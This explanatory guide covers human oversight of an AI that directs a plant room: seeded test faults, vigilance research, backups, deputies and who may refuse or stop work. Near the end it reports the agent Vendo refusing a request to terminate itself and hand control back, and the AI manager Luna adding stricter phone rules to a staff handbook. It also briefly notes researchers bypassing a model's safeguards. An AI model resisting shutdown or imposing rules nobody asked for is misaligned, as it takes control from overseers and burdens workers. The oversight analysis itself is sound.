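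Emergencies and sterile work are poor times for a test, because even a short interruption could do harm. For decisions about throwing a batch away, the software can send the owner an old photograph of a healthy jar with a recommendation to discard it, and keep the owner's answer from reaching the operator. The software must also label the fault as a test in the AI's records, or the AI may later treat a false amount as one the operator accepted.

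Operators should know that tests happen, but not when. An operator who doesn't know about the tests and discovers a false instruction may reasonably stop trusting the correct ones.

### How many faults are enough

If the operator catches 5 of 20 seeded faults, the best estimate of the catch rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47% (the 95% interval by Wilson's method).

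Twenty faults are enough to tell a poor checker from a good one, since the interval for somebody who caught 16 would be 58% to 92%. A rise from 5 catches to 8 after a week's training, however, would be too small to show that the training helped. With 25 catches out of 100, the interval narrows to 18% to 34%. Fewer faults can be enough to detect a very low catch rate. If the operator misses the first ten, the project team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 26% and can start looking for the reason.

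At eight instructions a morning, the operator receives 56 a week. Seeding 20 faults at two a week would take ten weeks, and the project may have changed the model or the operator by then. The result would also be an average over those ten weeks, which may hide a recent decline.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have seeded faults for years through *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners get feedback on these images, and the airport records how many each screener catches. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they resume work.

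Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport whose screeners caught 88% of the threats projected into X-ray images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. They had deliberately picked extra images that screeners had missed, and after correcting for this, they estimated that 34% of the images were unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through another object, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

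Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the score probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do well in a separate certification test. They warn that screeners might start looking for signs of editing instead of bombs. An operator could similarly learn to recognise false instructions from clues such as the lack of the AI's usual explanation.

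*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 88%. The figures come from different sources, so unrealistic images may not explain the gap, but the gap is a good reason to use a second kind of test. US officials also run covert tests at checkpoints. The US Government Accountability Office noted in 2019 that covert tests had found weaknesses in screeners' performance in 2017, and that the Transportation Security Administration had found weaknesses in its own testing process in 2015. In a plant room, the owner could stand beside the operator during a test, ready to stop the pouring, and see what the operator looks at.

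Somebody also has to collect the results. In 2016, GAO recommended that TSA make sure airports sent complete threat-image results to its national database, by hand where automatic uploading wasn't available. TSA has since done this. A small project can avoid gaps in its results by deciding who will add up the catches and on what date.

### People miss what they rarely see

Airports project fake threats into X-ray images of bags partly because people are bad at finding things that are rarely there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An operator who works with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time is close to the 1% end of that range.

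*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless item didn't reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in willingness, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

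In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Both explanations could be right, because someone whose mind has drifted still has to answer, and "nothing there" is the obvious guess.

The shift was larger in studies that told people after every case whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that such feedback keeps reminding people how rare the targets are. Other differences between the studies may also contribute, but the pattern suggests giving the operator feedback on seeded faults without also sending "correct, nothing was wrong" after every ordinary instruction.

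*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a seeding programme. Students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and only 10% of the real displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and pointed out the T afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays without raising more false alarms.

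In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because their eyes went first to shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, not because they inspected more of each display. If all the seeded faults in a plant room were wrong amounts, the operator might get better at noticing wrong amounts and remain just as likely to water the wrong tray. The catch rate would then overstate how well the operator catches every kind of error that the project hadn't seeded.

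The number of added targets or faults also matters. The 50 extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Two seeded faults a week would raise the share of wrong instructions in the plant room from 2% to only about 5%. That is enough to measure the operator's checking over time, but nobody knows whether it would make the operator check better.

### Other signs, and what each misses

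Seeded faults are slow to accumulate, so it helps to watch for cheaper signs between tests.

| Sign | What it may reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Attention may be fading if reviews get shorter, or if complicated cases take no longer than simple ones | Practice also makes people faster, and a message can stay open while nobody reads it |
| Questions asked | Someone who asks nothing when the stakes rise may have stopped checking | A clear message may need no questions |
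| Corrections by the operator | A correction that proves right shows that somebody looked | Corrections become rarer if the AI improves, and also if the operator gives up objecting |
| Agreement between two independent checkers | A disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong | Two people who approve everything agree every time |

Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking review times, overrides and requests for information, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. People may also adjust their behavior to whatever the employer measures. If the owner praises long reviews, the operator can leave the message open while doing something else.

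Two checkers provide more information if each records which errors they found, because the overlap can be used to estimate how many both missed. Suppose one checker finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four of these are the same. The first checker found four of the second checker's six, which suggests that the first catches about two-thirds of all errors and that there are about 12 in total. Together they found ten different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method works only if the checkers work separately, and it underestimates the total if neither can see some kinds of error.

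### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the tests show that the person is missing errors, a common recommendation is to have them record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and Mitchell and colleagues both include this step, but it didn't improve the results in the heart-sound trial.

The step is still useful for measuring how well the person does alone. It might also work better if, after a disagreement over a pot, the person needed new evidence before changing their answer, such as the pot's weight or a spoonful of soil from near the roots. Schlicker and colleagues didn't test that version.

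Comparing the operator's results with and without the AI can also show what needs fixing. If the operator finds 16 of 20 waterlogged pots alone but only 5 of 20 when following the AI's instructions, they know what to look for, so more training in feeling soil is unlikely to help. The owner should instead ask about time pressure, deference and whether anyone listens to objections. If the operator finds only five either way, training or a better probe makes more sense.

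### Fewer and weightier approvals

Asking the person about fewer decisions saves their attention and can also make errors more common among the cases they see. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the software can pick out 100 doubtful ones that include 15 of the 20 errors. If the person reviews only those 100, the share of wrong decisions in their queue rises from 2% to 15%. If they caught 20% of the errors when reviewing everything, they stopped four. With the shorter queue, they need to catch only about 27% of the 15 errors to do as well, and if they catch half, they stop seven or eight.

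Five errors then take effect without any review, so the method works only if the software reliably identifies doubtful cases and the other decisions can do little damage. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load and leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. Direct evidence is limited. Turan's result, that escalating everything can be less safe, came from a simulation without people, and the research on rare targets used letters and X-rays.

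### Rotation, breaks and practice without the AI

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and moving people between tasks. The evidence on how long someone can check without a break varies a great deal by job. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* contrasts radar operators, who detect less as time passes, with radiologists, who mostly improved as they worked through their mammograms. A mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the radiologist wants, whereas a radar signal disappears. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of shift research, finds that studies of how long people can work without a break often seem to contradict one another.

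A good reason to rotate operators in the plant room is that a replacement hasn't spent six months getting used to the AI being right. Fatigue is a weaker reason, because the plants don't move and watering takes only an hour. The owner could do the morning round once a month and compare notes with the operator afterwards.

Regular practice without the AI might plausibly cure rubber-stamping, but this hasn't been tested directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes scheduled practice and a periodic count of how many deliberately planted faults the person catches unaided. The count would at least show whether the person's skill is fading. Practice may do little for someone who has the skill but defers to the AI, as many people in the heart-sound trial did.

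### Making the overseer's job worth doing

Checking long lists of mostly correct decisions is dull, and some remedies change what the checker does. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of psychologists and computer scientists. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants had better experiences when they worked out where the AI was weak and concentrated on those answers, or when they made sure borderline cases were marked fairly.

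The participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, to understand how the AI reached its marks, to contribute something that mattered, and to talk to other checkers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a model of good work that covers stimulation, mastery, autonomy, relationships with others and tolerable demands. They didn't measure whether the advice they drew from this helps people catch more errors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* offers some support, because it found that motivation from the task itself reduces people's tendency to miss rare targets.

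In the plant room, the owner could make the operator responsible for finding out where the AI goes wrong, with time to experiment on a few pots and the authority to change the AI's instructions. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer shouldn't benefit from approving a decision. An operator paid per completed job does benefit, so it would be better to pay for their time.

Paying people for each error they catch could encourage needless objections. The experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also suggest that payment has a limited effect. Offering larger rewards for some targets than for others helped people find the rare ones, but rarity still affected their performance more than reward did.

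### When to drop the approval step

An approval step can fail even when the job is well designed and the person is willing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives one clear case, in which a competent reviewer needs more time than the decision allows. Preset limits should then replace approval for that action.

Cost can be another reason to drop a review. Rearranging the formula for when to call a person gives the lowest catch rate that makes a review worthwhile: its cost divided by the product of the AI's error rate and the loss from an error. With a review that costs 80p and an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, an operator who caught 5 of 20 seeded faults would lead to different decisions for different plants:

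| Loss from one error | Catch rate needed | Decision, given an interval of 11% to 47% |
|---|---|---|
| £400 (shelf of cultures) | 10% | Keep the review |
| £100 (tray of rare herbs) | 40% | Seed more faults before deciding |
| £10 (basil plant) | 400% | Drop the review, because even a perfect checker would cost too much |

The calculation leaves out the small cost of needless rejections. It also uses the seeded catch rate, which is probably too high, so the cultures pass only narrowly and need another safeguard. Where an error could injure someone, the project shouldn't rely on a financial calculation to decide.

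Schlicker and colleagues suggest defining success either as the person and the AI together doing better than the AI alone, or as their doing at least no worse than the person alone. If the project's records show that the operator's changes to watering amounts make the plants worse on average, the approval step fails by the first definition. The operator can still report wet soil or a broken pot without approving each amount.

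Physical limits can replace some of the protection. A water tank could hold only one day's supply, and a cut-out could switch off the heater at 28°C whatever the AI requests. These limits restrict the size of an error but don't detect it, so they have to account for errors that repeat. If a potted plant can take 600 ml of unnecessary water before its roots suffer, and someone independent inspects it every three days, the limit should be 200 ml a day.

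The limit on a decision to throw a batch away can be a fixed delay, such as a week in the isolation box. If a decision has no workable limit and no checker who catches errors, a person should make it from the start, with the AI supplying information.

Once the project team drops an approval step, it should tell everyone and remove the approver's name from the form. Otherwise, somebody may remove the heater's cut-out because they think a person is still checking the temperature.

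## Keeping the work going when a person or the AI is missing

A cut-out that switches off the heater at 28°C protects the cultures from a bad decision, but it doesn't help the basil if the operator has flu or if the AI stopped on Friday evening and nobody has noticed.

*Key-person dependence* means that one person's absence stops the arrangement or leaves it unsafe. When an AI decides and a person acts, the plants may depend on one operator because nobody else waters them. The AI may also depend on one person, the maintainer, who pays for it, holds its passwords, restarts its computer and keeps its notes. In London, the builder is both the operator and the maintainer.

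### The job that nobody lists

The operator's absence is obvious because the pots dry out, but the maintainer's work is easier to overlook because it comes in short bursts that may be months apart. When the London builder installed Claude on the laboratory's computer, logging it in through a web browser was "the one step that needed a human", according to TC Lab Blog. Claude then ran every 15 minutes by itself, and people can easily forget about a login until it expires.

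Small faults can also stop the work. *It Started with a Side Project*, an engineer's account of running an AI agent around the clock on a desktop computer, describes how the computer kept going to sleep in the first week. Someone sitting beside the computer can fix that in seconds and may never think of it as maintenance. But if the only person with the password is on a plane, the AI stops until they land.

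The task list for the invented plant room has this gap too, because it leaves out paying the AI's bill. An AI that has stopped sends no warnings, so the owner may assume nothing is wrong.

A maintainer who also oversees the AI has a conflict of interest. An overseer should be willing to stop the AI when something looks wrong, but the maintainer then has to manage without it, find the fault and get it running again. Suppose the owner does both jobs and suspects on a Friday evening that a new model's watering amounts are too high. Stopping the AI would mean a weekend of extra work, worth perhaps £100, while leaving it running with a real fault would ruin £400 of plants. Stopping then makes sense only if the chance of a fault is above 25%. If a deputy and a printed table of watering amounts reduced the cost of stopping to £10, a 2.5% chance would be enough. A good fallback therefore improves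 the owner's oversight even if nothing breaks.

The maintainer can also edit the logs that others would use to judge the AI or the maintainer. And if other people know the AI will stop working when the maintainer leaves, they may be slow to criticise.

### Sol, the tomato plant

Sol, a tomato plant that Claude tended in Boise, Idaho, shows the second dependence clearly, because machines did most of the operator's daily work. The developer Martin DeVido made it a rule not to water the plant or switch on its light himself. According to *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, an outsider's retelling, the run began with a seed on 24 November 2025 and ended 100 days later, on 4 March 2026, with six to eight ripe tomatoes.

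Claude woke every 15 to 30 minutes. It read the air temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, soil moisture at two probes and the difference between leaf and air temperature, and looked at the plant through a camera. It then decided which of six devices to run: the lamp, heat mat, humidifier, water pump and two fans. It usually gave 200 ml of water at a time.

A hundred days of this makes between 4,800 and 9,600 cycles, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In *CLAUDE + SOL*, DeVido (posting as @d33v33d0) explains that he wrote the controlling program himself and gave Claude a "sleep" tool. At the end of each cycle, Claude used the tool to set how long it would sleep and to record what it had observed and done. The program then kept this summary and cleared the rest of the cycle from Claude's working memory. The retelling also mentions another layer that consolidated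 these notes.

Notes like these can make a project less dependent on one person's memory, because a deputy or a different model could read them and carry on. But if Claude wrote a wrong conclusion into a summary, it started the next cycle without the readings that might have corrected the mistake.

About a month into the run, the system crashed. The crash is dated to Day 30 in Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the notice for a talk by DeVido, and to Day 34 in the retelling. According to the retelling, the cause was a recursion error (code that keeps calling itself) on an Arduino, a small control board. When Claude came back online, every device was off and the plant was wilting. Claude switched on the lamp, heat mat and fan and gave the plant emergency water, and the leaves recovered.

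Accounts of the rescue make it sound quicker than it probably was. Vedhathiri, in *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support*, reports that Claude stabilised the plant within minutes. HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* reports that the AI detected the problem and quickly restored the equipment. But the retelling quotes a closing journal in which Claude recalled "14 hours of darkness when the system went down". These accounts are compatible if the minutes are counted from when Claude came back online. In that case, Claude was down too and couldn't have detected the failure when it happened.

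The same crash could have been worse later, because the plant's water use increased. The plant used about 1,200 ml a day at around Day 30, so at that average rate it needed 700 ml in 14 hours. By Day 100 it used 2,200 ml a day and would have needed nearly 1,300 ml in the same time. An estimate of the time to harm that was right in December could therefore have been far too long by March.

Anthropic's notice also lists a "guardian daemon for fail-safe recovery". A daemon is a program that runs constantly in the background, and a guardian of this kind usually works as follows:

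1. The main program records the time at the end of every cycle.
2. The guardian checks that record every few minutes.
3. If the record is too old, the guardian restarts the main program.
4. If restarting fails several times, the guardian puts the equipment into a safe condition and calls a person.

It is unclear how much of this work Sol's guardian did, or whether DeVido added it before or after the crash. A working guardian with a 45-minute limit would have cut a 14-hour outage to about an hour, if it could also reset the control board. Like the alarm for missing data, the guardian should run on separate hardware.

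The phrase "zero human intervention" in Anthropic's notice describes the daily care much better than the whole project. Semafor reports that DeVido spent several months building the system, plants the seedlings, and funds the work with proceeds from a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that fans created after Sol became popular. A photograph in the retelling shows the fruit in trellis netting, which none of Claude's six devices could have hung. If the pump drew from a tank, somebody must have refilled it, because the plant used well over 100 litres.

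There is no sign that DeVido secretly helped, and people could follow the run on a public web page. But he was the person best placed to know whether anyone had intervened, and his project was more impressive if nobody had. Refusing to rescue the plant was a reasonable rule for an experiment with one tomato, but a project that needs its plants to survive should arrange for help in advance.

### When the provider withdraws the model

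A project can lose its AI even when its maintainer is healthy and its computer works. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 to only a few partners. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. Three days later, neither was available to any customer.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

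The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that this did not justify withdrawing the model, because other public models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks and to work with the government on future releases, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes his public statement that the two sides had worked together "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

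Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline on 12 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the gap down. Whoever was right about the safeguards, a plant project that relied on Fable 5 could not have shortened the outage.

The project could still have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which kept working, perhaps by editing one line in a settings file. But the order arrived at 10:21 on a Friday night in London. If the only person with the password had just left for a week's holiday, the project could have lost a week waiting for a five-minute fix.

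Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, and warned that it would block harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A watering decision is unlikely to trigger the classifier, but an AI that also repairs its own control programs might. The project should therefore record which model made each decision, and treat a returning model as new until someone has checked some of the model's work.

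Payment for Fable 5 also changed. Several subscription plans included it only up to a limit, and only until 7 July. After that, users had to pay for it with usage credits, so a subscriber whose maintainer was away could have regained the model on 1 July and lost it again a week later. Models also change without a dispute. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a later version with a new price and a new name for programs to call, and somebody has to decide whether to switch to it.

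A second provider is a useful backup but not a fully independent one, because one government can affect two American providers in the same month. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. Few people lost anything they relied on, because the model was not yet in general use. A project could avoid this risk by running a freely downloadable model on its own computer, but it would then depend more on whoever maintains that computer.

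Nationality could also affect who keeps access to a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises that the order requires AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check, an American owner could have kept the model while a British deputy lost it.

### The availability sum

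*Availability* is the share of time that something is working or present. If the arrangement needs every part at once, and the parts fail independently, its availability is the product of theirs. Suppose the sensors are available 99% of the time, the network 99%, the AI service 99.5% and the one operator 90%:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.90 = 0.878

Something is missing about 12% of the time, or 45 days a year, and most of this is due to the operator. An AI service that never failed would raise the share of time with nothing missing only to 88.2%, saving less than two days a year.

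Now add a second operator who is also available 90% of the time and whose absences have nothing to do with the first one's. Both are away only 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of the time, so at least one is available 99% of the time:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.99 = 0.965

The two operators' absences are likely to overlap because they may catch the same flu, live on the same snowed-in road or both go away at Christmas. Suppose shared causes keep both away 3% of the time. If each is away 10% of the time in total, each must be away for separate reasons about 7.2% of the remaining time. The chance that both are away is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072 × 0.072, or about 3.5%, which is more than three times the 1% expected if their absences were independent.

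| Arrangement | Everything available | Days a year with something missing |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 0.878 | 45 |
| Two operators, independent absences | 0.965 | 13 |
| Two operators, away together 3% of the time for a shared reason | 0.941 | 22 |

All these rates are invented, but a project can check its own from a diary. If two operators were each away for about 36 days last year, both would have been away on about four days if their absences were independent. If both were away on 13 days, their absences probably have a common cause, and a deputy from a different household or with different holidays might help more than a third person like the first two.

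When the arrangement needs two parts at the same time, it is better for them to fail together than separately. If the sensors and the network are each available 99% of the time and always fail in the same power cuts, both are available 99% of the time, compared with about 98% if they failed independently. Shared causes of failure are a problem when one part is supposed to replace another. For instance, DeVido's company has eight growing pods in the field, according to *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*. If they run the same software, one bad update could stop all eight, so none would be much of a backup for the others.

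The sum also leaves out the maintainer. Suppose the AI's computer needs a restart or a new login once a month. The fix takes an hour when the maintainer is around, but the maintainer is away 10% of the time, in trips of a week. A fault during a trip lasts three and a half days on average. In a typical year, the 10.8 faults at home lead to about 11 hours of lost time, and the 1.2 during trips lead to about 101. Trips therefore account for about nine-tenths of the lost time, and a deputy with the password could prevent nearly all of that share.

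An availability of 99.5% for the AI service allows less than two days of outage a year, so a 19-day suspension would use up about ten years' allowance. One suspension isn't enough to estimate how often to expect another, so it makes more sense to ask whether the plants would survive 19 days without the model than to adjust the 99.5% figure.

### How long the gap lasts

An operator who is present on 90% of days over a year could miss every tenth day or 36 days in a row. Potted plants that can go two days without water would survive the first pattern but not the second.

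In the invented plant room, the operator waters each morning. One missed visit leaves the pots without water for 48 hours, which is their limit, and a second in a row takes them past it. If each day's absence were independent of the day before, one operator would miss two or more days in a row about three times a year. Two operators whose absences were also independent of each other would both miss the same two or more days in a row about once in 28 years. But illness usually lasts for several days, so this would happen far more often in practice.

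It helps to compare each likely gap with the times to harm:

| What is missing | For how long | What happens without a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 30 minutes | Nothing |
| Operator | One morning | The pots reach their two-day limit |
| Operator | Five days | The pots dry out, and mould can spread from a suspect batch |
| Owner | Ten days | Little, as long as suspect batches can wait in isolation |
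| Deciding AI | 19 days | The pots suffer if the operator can't judge the watering; then moving plants and ordering chemicals fall behind |
| Power to the heater on a cold night | Three hours | The cultures pass their two-hour limit |

A heater outage does harm sooner than any other, so a battery or a second heat source may be more useful than a second AI provider. For the pots, the first backup should be a deputy.

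### Choosing a safe state

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often small AI-directed projects lose a person, or whether deputies and drills help. The steps below are based on reasoning and cases such as Sol.

The first is to define a *safe state*, a condition that the equipment can hold without the AI or the operator and in which harm is slow or absent. Each device needs its own setting, because turning everything off may not be safe. Claude found Sol's equipment in that state after the crash. In the plant room, the thermostat could hold 21°C, the lamps could follow a plug-in timer, the fan could stay on and the jars could stay sealed. A water pump, if the project has one, is usually safer off, because a pump that sticks on can flood the room.

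The definition should include how long the room can stay in that state. The tray of mint lost 600 grams in three days, or about 200 ml of water a day. A two-litre reservoir with a wick would supply it for about ten days, which is long enough for the owner to find help. Basil may use water faster, so the project would have to measure each tray.

The next step is to build these basic limits into simple local controls. TC Lab Blog explains that the London heater's plug takes commands over the local network, with no cloud service or subscription. The thermostat therefore keeps working if the internet fails. This Time Self-Hosted (2022), a technology blog, describes a commercial thermostat whose temperature sensor and wall switch communicate directly by Bluetooth, so they can keep working without the internet or even the home network.

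An even simpler control is a timer inside the plug. A contributor to the forum thread *Shelly + ESPHome to act as a thermostat in case HA crashes* recommends a fixed off-timer, which turns the heating off after a set time even if the Wi-Fi or the main controller is down. The timer protects against overheating but not cold. It also depends on the plug working, and the London plug repeatedly overheated and crashed, so the 28°C cut-out should be a separate device.

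The project can test the whole safe state by switching off the AI's computer for a weekend while somebody stays close enough to step in.

### A deputy who can get in

The project should name a deputy for the operator and one for the maintainer. One person can do both, but watering forty pots and restarting a computer take different skills. In the plant room, the owner is unlikely to suit either role, because the owner works elsewhere and is probably the maintainer already.

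Deputies should train by doing the job. Someone who has only watched won't know how a light pot feels or that the door sticks, so the operator's deputy should do a full round every month without the operator in the room. The maintainer's deputy should restart the computer, log the AI in again and switch it to the backup model at least once. They can also have the backup model plan a week's watering from the AI's notes, then compare its amounts with those actually used before anyone depends on that model.

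Both the maintainer and the deputy need access to the passwords, the payment account and the notes. Separate logins are better than a shared one, because the project can cancel one person's login without locking out the other. Login codes are easy to overlook. If the service sends them to the maintainer's phone, the deputy may be unable to log in even with the password.

Prepaid credit can also run out. With the camera, the London builder's figures came to about $16 a day, so $100 of credit would last about six days. A low-balance warning should go to both people early enough for either to act.

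People should be able to read the notes without the AI, and there should be a copy somewhere other than the AI's computer. The notes should include things the maintainer has never thought to write down, such as which cable is loose.

### A page that works without the AI

The manual fallback should fit on one printed page beside the door. Paper matters because the same event may take out the computer that holds the instructions. Cubbage, in *The Wait Is Over*, a farm consultant's opinion column, recalls how hackers locked up an Iowa farm cooperative in 2021, leaving the systems that managed grain intake and livestock feed schedules dark. For the plant room, the page could read:

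If the AI has sent nothing for 12 hours, the person leaves the thermostat alone, but unplugs the heater at the wall if the room is above 27°C. They then lift every pot and water only the light ones, giving each mint 100 ml and each basil 200 ml. The person puts any cloudy or fuzzy jar in the isolation box and throws nothing away. They write the time and what they did on the sheet below, then phone the maintainer. If there is no answer in an hour, they phone the deputy.

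These amounts will be worse than the AI's on most days, but they only have to keep the plants alive, and a deputy who has never seen the plants can follow them.

The instruction to pull out the plug comes from a small failure in London, described on TC Lab Blog. The builder wanted to let the overheated smart plug cool down and wrote a script that marked the thermostat as disabled and switched the plug off. The thermostat program switched it back on, so the builder had to stop the whole program. A deputy who didn't know the program existed could have kept pressing "off" while the heater kept coming back on.

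The fallback needs equipment as well as written instructions. Farmers used to guide their planters with a mechanical arm that scratched a line in the soil. Planters now rely on satellite guidance, and Cubbage observes that they sit idle when the signal drops. If a project later buys a pump for watering, it should keep the measuring jug so that a person can still water by hand.

Returning after an absence also needs a rule. An AI that has been off for three days still has Friday's plan in its notes but has no record of what the deputy did. Before it gives any instruction, somebody should enter what is written on the sheet beside the door, and the software should mark every old request as expired and take new readings.

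### Rehearsing an unannounced absence

A drill shows whether all this works when nobody has prepared for it. Everyone should agree in advance to hold drills, but only one person, who is neither the operator nor the deputy, should know the date. That morning, this person tells the operator to stay at home and not to answer messages from the AI. Nobody tells the deputy, who has to find out about the missed watering through the same calls and deadlines as in a real absence.

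The person running the drill records when the AI noticed that nobody had come, and when the deputy saw the message, entered the room and watered the first pot. The same person ends the drill early if the plants are at risk. In the plant room, the pots have already gone 24 hours without water when the operator fails to arrive, so a sensible rule is to send the operator in that evening if the deputy hasn't come. That leaves about half a day before the two-day limit.

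A second drill should remove the maintainer. The organiser stops the AI's computer at a quiet time, and the maintainer doesn't help. The drill tests whether anyone notices and whether the deputy can get the AI working again without phoning for a password. It should end only when the restarted AI has sent a new instruction and the operator has carried it out. Checking that the computer is on isn't enough, since the agent in Proof of Corn kept logging decisions while a question from its operator went unanswered.

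A third drill blocks the usual model, as the June order did, and leaves everything else running. Work continues almost as normal if the backup model produces sensible amounts. Otherwise, the operator uses the printed page.

One successful drill is limited evidence, because a deputy who arrives in 40 minutes on a Tuesday in May may be 200 miles away on Boxing Day. At least one drill should therefore fall at an awkward time. The project should also repeat the drills whenever it changes the deputy, the model or the locks. If the deputy has the right password but no key to the building, it is much better to find out during a drill, when the operator is at home with the spare key.

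## Who may refuse, who can stop the work and who answers for it

A deputy with a key and a password can enter the plant room and shut down the AI's computer, but may not know whether the owner wants them to. The operator has the same doubt each time an instruction looks wrong. An owner can remove it by settling in advance who holds four separate powers:

- *Deciding* means choosing what should happen, such as how much water the basil gets.
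- *Refusing* means declining one instruction while everything else carries on.
- *Stopping* means halting the whole process, so that the AI sends no more instructions and the equipment goes into its safe state.
- *Changing the rules* means altering the limits, the task list or the conditions of work that govern later decisions.

The London builder holds all four. The difficulties start when the operator works for somebody else. Suppose the AI asks a paid operator to pour 300 ml into each pot in a £100 tray of rare herbs. The operator pours it and the roots rot. In a carelessly arranged project, this might be the position:

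| | AI | Operator | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides the amount | Yes | No | Can overrule it later |
| Can refuse the instruction | Does not apply | No, because the owner pays only for completed jobs | Yes |
| Can stop the process | No | No, because only the owner has the password | Yes |
| Can change the rules | Yes, for watering | No | Yes |
| Has to do the work | No | Yes | No |
| Gets the blame | No | Yes, because the log has the operator pouring the water | Only if somebody asks who set it up this way |

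The operator has the duty and takes the blame but has none of the powers. A contract that said "the operator may refuse" would change little if the operator still lost the payment by refusing. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US government agencies, similarly argues that reviewers can satisfy a formal requirement while lacking the information, time or support to challenge a system.

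A stop also has to work without the AI's agreement. Lichtenberg reports that when a *Fortune* journalist asked the purchasing agent Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a person, it refused. Vendo may have been right to refuse, since a prankster could have sent the same message, but an operator who smells burning needs to be able to stop the work with a switch instead of a request.

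The power to change the rules deserves the most care, because whoever has it can take away the other powers. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, was watching staff through the shop's cameras when it saw a worker using a phone during a slow hour, and it added stricter phone rules to the employee handbook. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs called the moment "dystopian". In a plant room, an AI with this power could respond to three refusals by requiring a photograph and a written explanation for each one. The rule would look reasonable, but the operator would probably refuse less often.

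### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines a *moral crumple zone* as a person who works with an automated system and takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The blame protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a reading that suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that without human failures the accident would have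 been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

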